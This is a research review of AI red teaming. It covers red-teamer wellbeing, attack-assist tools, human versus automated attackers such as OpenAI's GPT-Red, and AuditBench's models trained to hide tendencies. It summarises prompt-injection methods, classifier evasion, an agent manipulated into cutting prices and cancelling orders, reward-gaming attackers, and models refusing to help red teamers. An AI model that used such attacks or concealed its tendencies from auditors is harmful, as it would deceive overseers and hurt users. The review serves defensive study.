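Some assignments require people to spend hours trying to get a model to produce cruel text. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this can do a different kind of harm from content moderation, because red teamers have to act as the abuser rather than review disturbing posts that others have made. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character, even though they knew it was not real.

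Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The interviews in *AURA* (2024) also found that as people got better at attacking a model, they could feel worse about themselves for what they had made it write. Interviews can show that this happens to some people but not how often, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question.

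Kim and colleagues gave their 20 participants psychological questionnaires before and after the session. They found stress and more negative feelings about the participants' own group, along with a greater sense of agency from protecting others. The study covered one session and had no comparison group. The researchers had turned away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, so a less carefully screened group might react worse. By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 red teamers felt positive about the work, according to Pendse and colleagues.

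Firmer numbers exist for content moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and studied 45 people in the United States who worked either as moderators or in other technology support jobs. About 26% of the moderators in each sample had scores indicating probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% had scores indicating depression. The American moderators had much more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress than the other support workers. Moderators who thought less of their workplace culture were more depressed, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure does not determine the risk by itself. These rates should not be applied to red teamers, because moderators may see hundreds of real images a day, whereas many red teamers work with text for a few hours.

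None of these studies measured whether distress changes how many failures people find. Ahmad and colleagues list lower productivity among the possible harms but give no data. Distressed red teamers might leave, avoid the worst topics or become so used to harmful answers that they miss the milder ones, but this is conjecture. There is reason to protect people either way, but an organiser could test for an effect on findings by randomly varying the daily limit on disturbing work and comparing findings per hour over several weeks.

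Employers' precautions are mostly simple. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes clear warnings, encouragement to take breaks and switch to milder tasks, and a preview that let reviewers skip a transcript. *STAR* gave people time to rest, let them opt out, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. OpenAI recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. But *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers often do such work with little or no warning. Automating the attacks doesn't remove the exposure to harmful content, since someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder and abuse that an AI attacker had elicited.

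If most of a team opts out of a topic, a lack of findings there is weak evidence about the model, so the organiser should record what people skipped and find willing replacements. One common reason for opting out is not wanting to attack one's own demographic group. In *STAR*, red teamers who attacked their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders did so in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Group membership mattered more for judging the answers, where members saw hate speech in 50% of the relevant conversations and outsiders in 41%. An organiser can therefore excuse people from attacking their own group with little apparent effect on the results, but will still need some of them to read the answers.

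## Giving red teamers tools

Software can suggest inputs to a red teamer, explain which parts of an input affected the target, score how close an attempt came to working, and record what people have already tried. The table shows how each might help someone trying to get a travel company's assistant to reveal another customer's booking.

| Function | What the red teamer gets | What the organiser has to supply |
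| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting | Ten rewordings of a request that the assistant refused | A language model that is willing to write attacks |
| Explaining | The refused request, with the most influential words highlighted | Usually access to the inside of the target |
| Scoring | The estimated chance that a safety filter will block the message | A filter or judge that returns a number |
| Recording | Everything colleagues have tried on the same scenario | A shared log that people keep up to date |

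Most tools combine several of these functions, so testing a whole tool seldom shows which part helped. The most direct measurement of a tool's value comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, timed contractors as they attacked the same target with and without tools.

### Attacking a story filter

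The target was a classifier that filtered fiction written by a language model. The language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier, a smaller model, estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence. An injury was anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. An attack succeeded if the last sentence of a passage introduced an injury but the classifier passed it.

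Ziegler and colleagues chose this task partly because people without special training could recognise a failure. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries, although it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. But contractors trying to fool it needed an average of only 20 minutes to find each failure, even without the tool.

The basic web page already displayed the classifier's score for whatever passage a contractor typed. The tool also highlighted in yellow the words that most influenced the score. To find them, it calculated how much the score would change if the numbers representing each word inside the classifier changed slightly. When a contractor clicked on a word, another language model proposed replacements that fit the surrounding text, and the tool ranked them by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could still write whatever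 they liked.

One recorded attack began with a passage about someone searching rubble for survivors among a hundred bodies, which the classifier scored at 0.67. Suggested substitutions lowered the score to 0.27 and then to 0.066. The attacker then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. More suggestions lowered it to 0.0059, another edit by hand raised it to 0.072, and further suggestions brought it down to 0.0034. After a few last changes it reached 0.002, 23 minutes after the start. The suggestions accounted for most of the drop, while the attacker had to keep the passage readable and make sure it still described an injury.

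### How much time the tool saved

Ziegler and colleagues also attacked a hardened version of the classifier. They had retrained it on attacks that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks that contractors made with the tool. These three sources supplied about 11% of its training examples. The last column of the table converts the average times into successes per eight-hour day.

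| Classifier | Tool | Minutes per success (95% interval) | Successes in eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No | 20 (16 to 24) | 24 |
| Original | Yes | 13 (12 to 14) | 37 |
| Hardened | No | 44 (31 to 67) | 11 |
| Hardened | Yes | 26 (24 to 29) | 18 |

The tool made people about 1.5 times as fast against the original classifier (20 ÷ 13) and 1.7 times as fast against the hardened one (44 ÷ 26). If the four timings are independent, the 95% intervals for these ratios are roughly 1.2 to 1.9 and 1.1 to 2.5. The tool therefore very probably helped in both cases, but the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it helped more against the hardened classifier.

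Retraining the classifier had a larger effect than the tool. It made unaided contractors take 2.2 times as long per success (with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5) and assisted contractors twice as long. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes per success against the retrained classifier, while those without it had taken 20 minutes against the original. After retraining, an unaided contractor had about 13 fewer successes a day, and using the tool recovered seven or eight of them. The discovery rate is therefore likely to fall when a developer hardens a model between rounds of red teaming, even if the red team gets better tools.

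Whether such a tool is worth building depends on how many successes the organiser needs. At the earlier example's invented rate of $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, the tool saves $7 per success on the original classifier and $18 on the hardened one. If it costs $20,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 2,900 successes on the original classifier or 1,100 on the hardened one. An organiser collecting training data might need that many, but one hoping for 50 distinct faults would need another reason to build the tool, such as evidence that it leads to faults people would otherwise miss.

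Ziegler and colleagues timed the main evaluation carefully. Contractors clocked in and out, and the web page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. The researchers divided the total time spent, including time that produced no successes, by the number of successes. They also assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day without revealing which. The comparison with and without the tool was a smaller experiment, and they do not describe assigning the tool at random. If the faster contractors happened to use it more, some of the speed-up was due to them rather than the tool.

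### What the successes were worth

Many of the contractors' successes were borderline. In one attack on the hardened classifier, a character who has just clumsily killed someone remarks that a companion made it look easy the day before. The remark implies an earlier killing, which technically counts as a new injury but isn't graphic. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, the people who checked the attacks had no "unsure" option, so they labelled many doubtful cases as successes.

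Using the same tool, one of the researchers found a much worse failure after about an hour of attempts. In it, a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the same sentence then continues with unrelated advice about camouflaged ships. Ziegler and colleagues say that researchers and contractors searched in different ways. An organiser who saw only the contractors' results might have concluded that the hardened classifier failed only on hints and implications.

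A researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The attacks on the hardened classifier tended to describe milder injuries. Contractors with the tool were therefore spending twice as long to get less serious failures, so counting successes alone understates how much the retraining helped against them.

The team had wanted a filter that never failed as far as anyone could tell. It later concluded that the result fell well short of this and that its first announcement had been too positive. It blamed its own instructions for the borderline attacks. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they went to the edge of what counted as one. A badly chosen prize has the same effect, and paying more for blatant injuries might have prevented it here.

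The team also suspected that the hardened classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks in its training data, without becoming much safer against other attacks. Unaided attacks slowed down as much as assisted ones, so the classifier cannot have been reacting only to the tool's odd word choices. But the same contractors may also have had recognisable habits. Many of them had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, so the figures of 24 and 37 a day count successes, not distinct findings. The tool's effect on distinct findings per hour could be larger or smaller than a factor of 1.5.

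In the researchers' experience, the tool helped much more with blatant failures than with borderline ones, because lowering the score of a plainly violent sentence took many rounds of substitutions that would be very tedious by hand. That is plausible, but they did not time the work or test the highlighting and the substitutions separately.

The classifier was also small even for 2022, with 304 million parameters, and many of its mistakes were failures of comprehension. Swapping single words may work less well against a current model that can interpret a whole conversation. The closest current equivalent is a developer's staff attacking a safety classifier that guards a larger model, because they can see the classifier's scores and calculate which words affect them most. An outsider attacking a finished product usually sees only an answer or a refusal.

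### A written list

A much cheaper aid produced a larger gain in an earlier trial. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. Testers start from a list of abilities that any such software should have, such as handling negation, identifying which of two events came first, or working out whom "she" refers to, and write simple examples for each. Commercial programs that classified comments as positive or negative failed nearly every time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

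Eighteen people with some experience of language software spent two hours, including time for instructions, looking for faults in a model that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no help, six got short descriptions of the abilities, and six got both the descriptions and templates, which are sentences with blanks that software fills in many ways.

| Help given | Abilities tested | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
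| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 7.8 | 198 | 6.2 |

These are averages per person. People given only the list found 2.5 times as many bugs, because people without it kept testing the same few abilities. Templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of six. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which might have favoured those with more tools, but someone who had written no tests re-rated the bugs and got nearly identical totals.

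The list also helped professionals. A Microsoft team that maintained one of the commercial programs had already put the program through many rounds of testing and repair. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. There was no comparison session without CheckList, so five hours of focused testing may explain some of the discoveries.

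These models were far weaker than today's, and their failures were ordinary mistakes in understanding rather than breaches of a safeguard. But the list worked because people run out of ideas about where to look before they run out of time, which isn't specific to these models. A page of reminders also takes almost no effort to provide. As with assigned topics, though, people may not look at what the list leaves out.

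### Suggested attacks

Language models can take over more of the writing. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia passage and write questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. In the assisted versions of the task, a second model generated a question, which the worker could accept, change or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 1,931 people to twenty versions of the task and had three other workers check each question. They paid the same in every version, with a bonus for each valid question that the question-answering model got wrong.

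The table shows four of the versions in which workers tried to beat the target. "Trained on earlier attacks" means that the suggesting model was trained on questions people had written to beat similar targets.

| Help given | Seconds per question | Questions that beat the target | Minutes per confirmed success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 |
| Suggestions trained on ordinary questions, likeliest first | 61.1 | 2.3% | 58 |
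| Suggestions trained on earlier attacks, those the target did worst on first | 63.9 | 6.3% | 21 |
| The same, with a suggested answer as well | 44.2 | 9.5% | 11 |

(The first column gives medians, so dividing it by the second does not reproduce the third.)

All fifteen kinds of help reduced the time per success, by factors ranging from 1.4 to 7.3. The most effective combined a helper that had learned from past attacks with a filter that tried each suggestion on the target first. The factor of 7.3 is imprecise because the unaided figure is based on only about 37 successes, and picking the best of fifteen results slightly inflates it, but the difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

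Judging a tool by how quickly red teamers write each question can be misleading. With one kind of help, workers took 72 seconds per question, longer than people with no help, because the suggestions were complicated and needed more thought. But those workers had a success every 30 minutes instead of every 81.

The large gains also involve a change in the job. If software writes a question, finds that the target gets it wrong and supplies the answer, the worker mainly has to decide whether the question is fair. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the task resembles checking. The gains therefore don't show that people become seven times better at thinking of attacks, though this is an efficient use of people if the suggestions cover the failures that matter.

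*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that works on a similar principle but adapts to the user's choices. The user starts with a few examples on a topic. A language model writes 25 to 150 more like them, and the tool runs these on the target model and sorts them by how badly it did. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and starts another round, in which the language model imitates the examples the user kept.

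This lets someone work gradually towards a failure. One participant was looking for negative comments that a commercial program would classify as positive. The program gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive, "I didn't think the pizza was any good" 28%, a similar remark about Thai escargot 60%, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94%. Each step is simple, but few people would have had the patience to find the sequence by hand, or known that it existed.

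Ten people with machine learning backgrounds used both AdaTest and CheckList, in random order, for eight minutes on each task. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave CheckList a matching interface with live scores, and removed invalid examples and near-duplicates before counting failures. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone did worse with it in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task, and then by a single failure. The comparison is fair, and impressive because Ribeiro had also worked on CheckList. But eight minutes is short, and a tool that helps people exploit one weakness quickly has less of an advantage once they need to find the next one.

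Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a moderation program would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a page that showed the program's output as they typed. This figure is less reliable because everyone spent five minutes on the simpler page first and then ten with AdaTest. By the time they used AdaTest, they had learned something about the program, and their five minutes on the simpler page included the time they needed to think of a first idea.

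Participants wrote some comments from their own political viewpoint and others as someone from the opposite side. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked other raters whether they might really post these comments. The raters confirmed about twice as many of the comments written from the participant's own viewpoint as of the others. The tool supplied many sentences, but people still needed to know the community to recognise realistic ones.

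### Suggestions from newer models

The language models behind these tools have improved greatly since 2022, and so have the models they are used to attack. In the 2026 *PersonaTeaming* study, the eleven people who tried the persona tool first worked unaided for about ten minutes, then for another ten with a menu of risks and attack styles, and finally for about thirty with the persona tool. Because the persona session always came last and was the longest, we can't tell from the study how much the tool raised the rate of success.

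The study is more informative about how people use suggestions. Across the group, editing and success had a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match), with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.94. But people who made more edits also made more attempts, which may fully explain the correlation. Several participants said the suggestions were most useful for breaking a habit. One saw a suggestion to stress a character's technical knowledge, instead stressed the character's lack of technical support and an urgent piece of work, and succeeded.

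One participant also observed that most of the suggested rewrites sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. People held back when they used themselves as the persona. One said that writing "I" felt too close, while writing about someone else felt like an experiment. A tool that lets red teamers use an invented character may therefore lead them to make more extreme attempts, which matters when comparing its results with those of an unaided team.

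A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to help red teamers write attacks. Organisers may then need a model with fewer safeguards, and they have to decide whom they can trust with it. The model that helps the testers can also be the one they are testing. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes sessions in which practitioners looked for wrong answers from a question-answering program, using tests suggested by the same language model that ran the program. This is convenient, but a model may be poor at suggesting questions on subjects where it can't detect its own errors.

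### Highlighting and live feedback

The evidence is weaker for explanations than for suggestions. Redwood's highlighting followed an idea from *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), in which Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited quiz enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but computers could not. The questions were for Quizbowl, a contest in which each question starts with obscure clues and gets easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. While a writer typed, the page displayed the computer's five best guesses, marked the point at which the computer first got the answer right, and highlighted the words that had led it to that answer.

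In one case the answer was "conic section", and the page highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The author replaced the phrase containing those words with a formula, and the computer guessed "sphere". In another case, an author attacking a neural network changed the highlighted words repeatedly but never fooled it, and gave up.

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. One system's accuracy fell from 54% on ordinary questions to 32% on those from the first round. Human players answered about 90% of a sample of the new questions correctly, compared with 84% of ordinary ones, so the new questions were not simply harder. But nobody wrote questions without the page, and people who write quiz questions for fun might have done nearly as well without it by guessing what a computer would know.

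In interviews, several writers agreed that the page was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which had appeared so often in past questions that the computer recognised them instantly. One writer had not realised that a clue about Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue. The live guesses alone would have revealed this, so fast feedback may account for much of the benefit, and the highlighting may add little.

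The controlled trials do not settle this, because the comparison groups had fast feedback too. Redwood's contractors could see the score even without the tool, Bartolo's unaided workers saw the target's answer to each question, and both interfaces that Ribeiro and Lundberg compared showed live results. The reported gains therefore came on top of live feedback, and a red teamer who has had none could benefit more. If a developer has a safety classifier that returns a score, showing that score to its own red team is one of the easiest improvements to make. Showing it to the public is riskier, because real attackers can use it just as easily to work towards a low score.

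### Keeping a record

AdaTest also files every example a user keeps under a topic and subtopic, so each session produces an organised set of tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg took a small set they had built against Microsoft's program for judging comments and ran it on Google's. Most topics revealed failures immediately. Immigration revealed none at first, but one round of new suggestions found some. Saved tests give the next red teamer a starting point and let a developer check whether a new version has brought back an old fault.

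Red-teaming records are easier to interpret if they include the tool used. AdaTest's users had worked on some topics until failures became hard to find, and had then corrected the model. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested a model corrected in this way with a different tool, CoDev, and quickly found about five new kinds of failure in each topic. A log entry such as "nothing more found" therefore means only that people found no more failures with that tool. When that happens, switching tools may help more than adding people who use the same one.

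*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) extends record-keeping to small companies and individual developers who have to attack their own products. The developer adds each failure to a set of tests while revising the written instructions that govern the model. The paper also points to tools that map past attack prompts, so that red teamers can see which areas are crowded and which are empty. None of these works measured how much time a record saves. Records should save the most time on large teams, where people are most likely to repeat each other's work.

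### Access as a tool

Organisers can also help red teamers by giving them more access to the target model. A member of the public can only chat with it, but a developer can let red teamers write the first words of the model's answer and have it continue, or read the numbers that pass through the model while it works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such forms of access on the related task of discovering a tendency that a model is hiding.

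The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent, not a person, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden tendency and succeeded if any was right.

| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
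| --- | --- |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and the same three, with a helper model writing many prompts at once | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that adjusts the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three ways of prompting gave the auditor extra access, but they helped only when it could describe its request to a second program and get back a whole batch of prompts and answers. Even then, most of the gain came from models trained on documents about their tendency. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit, and the gain largely disappeared on those that also had the stronger training against confessing.

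Tools for looking inside the model gave mixed results. On the easiest group of targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder targets, they made little difference or made results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the auditor. They say this can happen because the auditor hardly uses the tool, can't separate the useful results from the noise, or sees the right evidence but fails to draw the right conclusion.

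A tool with a worse average can still be better at finding some kinds of failure. The conversation summaries lowered the overall rate, but with them the auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 when it had chat alone. It identified a tendency concerning animal welfare less often, in 37 investigations compared with 60. A team whose members use different tools may find more kinds of failure than one in which everyone uses the tool with the best average.

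A skilled person might do better than this auditor, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and might write a good batch of prompts without a helper. But all three reasons for the gap could easily apply to people, especially those who first see a tool on the first morning of a two-day exercise. An organiser can check for each reason by logging how often people open the tool, asking them to mark the results that seemed important, and reading their conclusions.

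### Trying a tool before relying on it

Measured effects range from a tool that cut an AI auditor's success rate by more than a third to one that gave crowdworkers seven times as many successes per hour. An organiser therefore can't assume that a tool will have the same effect on a new target, and a short trial is worthwhile. The trial can be shorter if the effect is larger. Suppose two groups work the same number of hours and only one has the tool. If the tool multiplies successes by seven, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting this once the groups have a dozen successes between them. If it multiplies them by 1.5, as Redwood's did on its original classifier, they need about 200 successes for the same chance.

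At the speeds Redwood measured on that classifier, 200 successes would take 50 to 55 hours of work. A trial of that size is impractical on a target where each success takes a day or more. These figures also treat successes as independent, so a team that keeps reusing one trick would need more successes. For a well-defended target, the organiser can test the tool on an easier version first, though in both Redwood's and Sheshadri's experiments the target's training changed how much people or agents could achieve with the same tool. An aid that takes little effort to provide, such as a written list, needs no trial because little is lost if it doesn't help.

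## Comparing people with automated search

A script or an AI model can now run the whole red-teaming loop of writing an attack, testing it on the target and using the result to write the next one, so organisers have to decide which work still needs people. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compared people with automated search on the same AI targets. Automated search did better in two and worse in the third, and much of the disagreement comes from how each study counted the people.

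### Scripts on a hacking platform

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user had to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string, called a flag, that it was instructed to protect. Users could type attempts into a chat page or send them from a program, for which Dreadnode supplied sample code. Obtaining the flag proved that an attack had worked, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

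Users tried an average of about four challenges each, for roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs. In 347 of these pairs, the user automated at least some attempts. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of those pairs, compared with 47.6% of the pairs where they did everything by hand.

Automation's higher success rate is unlikely to be due to people using it mainly on the easier challenges. Based on the published figures for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the people who automated, almost exactly what they did solve. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only a handful of people used it on some of them.

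Differences between the people are harder to rule out. Users chose their own method, and someone who writes a program to solve a free puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. About 41% of users never solved anything.

The labels also depended partly on users' persistence. Users did not report their method, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. They grouped attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. A session with over 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 in any minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. A statistical model then sorted the less obvious sessions, relying most on the number of attempts, and two AI models judged the ones it flagged. Someone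 who gave up after five tries would normally count as manual, while someone who kept going was more likely both to succeed and to be labelled automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

### What volume does by itself

Only 1.97% of the attempts on Crucible succeeded. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a given number of independent tries, at that rate and at the rates for the easiest and hardest challenges.

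| Tries | Easiest challenge (28.14% per try) | Average (1.97%) | Hardest challenge (0.03%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 93% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 18 | 99.7% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% | 3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 26% |

At the average success rate, a program that is no more likely than a person to succeed on each attempt will solve far more challenges by trying more often. Volume matters less on the easiest and hardest challenges. Almost anyone could solve the easiest by hand, and on the hardest, 6% of users who automated succeeded, compared with 4% of those who didn't. Attempts also aren't independent. Sending the same failed idea a thousand times helps little, while a person who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

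It is unclear how many extra attempts automation added. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. They also count 868 automated sessions. At that average, those sessions would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the data. If their other figures are right, the automated average was closer to 70.

In one session, an automated program tried to get a chatbot with database access to reveal the contents of a forbidden table. It failed 613 times with variations on one request, and few people would have kept going for that long. Then, after a small change of wording, the chatbot refused the request but listed the table's contents anyway. On another challenge, someone working by hand presented the request as a word game and got the flag on the twelfth attempt.

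People who succeeded by hand were often faster. The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times as fast, although those two medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also point out that the comparison favours manual work, because people don't usually write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes, which leaves the slower puzzles for automation.

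The study counted the users who reached the flag but not the different ways they reached it. Its results support using automation to break a specified target, but they don't show which method would find more separate faults.

### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with automated attacks and a human contest. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had often relied on fixed lists of old attacks. For example, one model trained to resist prompt injection failed on 2% of a fixed set, but on 96% of the same kind of task when the attack could adapt.

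The automated attack in the comparison was an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and their results. At each step, the program gives several of these to a language model, which writes eight new versions. The program tries these on the target, and a second language model scores how close each came to succeeding, from 1 to 10. The best go back into the pool, which reserves space for attacks of different lengths and styles. Without the scores, the program could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and would be searching at random.

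The search and the human contest shared 29 prompt injection scenarios. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

The perfect human score comes from pooling the results of everyone who took part. Suppose 200 people attempt a scenario and each has only a 2% chance of breaking it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. An automated search with a 69% chance would be far better than any one of those people but still less likely to succeed than the group.

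The search, by contrast, ran once per scenario, with up to 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot from run to run, so restarts would probably have broken some of the remaining nine scenarios. Three independent runs would raise a 69% chance of success to 97% if the chance were the same in every scenario. The gain would probably be smaller, because the search may always succeed in some scenarios and never in others. Longer runs look less promising, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

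Whether pooling is fair depends on the decision. Everyone can attack a public product at the same time, so a developer who wants to know whether somebody will break it should look at the pooled result. An organiser choosing between hiring one more red teamer and running the search again should look at the individual results. Those results were close, and they come from three people who did not spend equal effort on every scenario.

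The average contestant's success rate is no better as a baseline. Nasr and colleagues warn that most entries can come from beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Their own results show that the average can mislead. The contest paired each defended model with an undefended version facing the same task, and in 17 of 30 pairs a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended version. With one filter, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. More probably, different people entered the two challenges, or contestants used what they had learned in one on the other.

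People got more from each try than automated search did. The best contestant used as few as 50 tries, according to Nasr and colleagues. This helps against a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages, but it matters little to a developer who can query its own model as often as it likes.

The search also did worse on the stronger target. Against undefended models, it succeeded in every scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually within about 13 tries, but in only 75% of scenarios with GPT-5 Mini, where a typical success took 58 tries. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. Another of their automated attackers raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without showing any real weakness in the defence. Anthropic's crowdworkers had similarly exploited their pay with the insult template, so automated search still needs a well-chosen measure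 of success.

### An attacker trained for the job

Nasr and colleagues' search used a general-purpose model following instructions. Such attackers had a mixed record. OpenAI observed in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. In July 2026 the company described a model it had trained specifically to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain how they built it in *GPT-Red* (2026).

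OpenAI built GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5, then its best model, against a group of defending models that were also learning. Training rewarded GPT-Red for making a defender do something specific and harmful, such as leaking private data, and rewarded the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as the equivalent stage for one of the company's recent products.

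To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

This gap is much larger than in the other two studies. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios that contained human-written attacks, had the models write replacements, and compared average success rates. The 13% therefore seems to describe individual human-written attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of succeeding, 20 of them would break a scenario about 94% of the time. People of similar ability could therefore score 13% in one study and 100% in the other.

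Access to the target also matters. GPT-Red could try a draft on the target, see what the target did, get feedback from AI judges and revise the draft before submitting it. People in the original competition could also make repeated attempts, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of attempts behind the human figure, so readers cannot tell from it whether people and GPT-Red had equal chances to learn.

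GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. Much of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore came from feedback, and training added more.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues let one attacker learn from the result of each try and gave another the same number of separate tries. The one that could learn succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries. The formula for independent tries therefore understates what a program can do with a thousand attempts if it uses the results well. Organisers outside OpenAI cannot use GPT-Red, which the company keeps internal, but they can let an ordinary model test its attacks and revise them based on the results, as long as it does not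 refuse to write them.

Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that it missed. The comparison could not test whether GPT-Red can invent scenarios, because people had written every scenario and chosen every goal in advance.

The evidence is more favourable to GPT-Red on new classes of attack. An early version found that planted text could imitate the target's own reasoning, so the target treated the attacker's instructions as conclusions it had already reached. Success rates for these attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues had not seen the technique before, although another research group discovered it at about the same time. Automated search can therefore invent a technique, at least when someone has already set the goal.

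GPT-Red also succeeded against a working product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. People again decided what would count as harm, with OpenAI's researchers setting GPT-Red three goals. They also gave it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three goals against the real agent, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

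These results are about prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that build up over a long conversation, so its lead over people may be smaller there. OpenAI also has a stake in the result because it argues that human red teaming is too slow to keep up with its models, though it plans to keep using human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

### AI agents and professional security testers

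*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Both the professionals and the agents had to decide for themselves what to attack. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, of which they counted the first ten. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at once in this test, and a further step checks their findings before submission.

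The researchers scored each vulnerability on how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do. The table's averages for the professionals and its counts of valid reports are calculated from the published results.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
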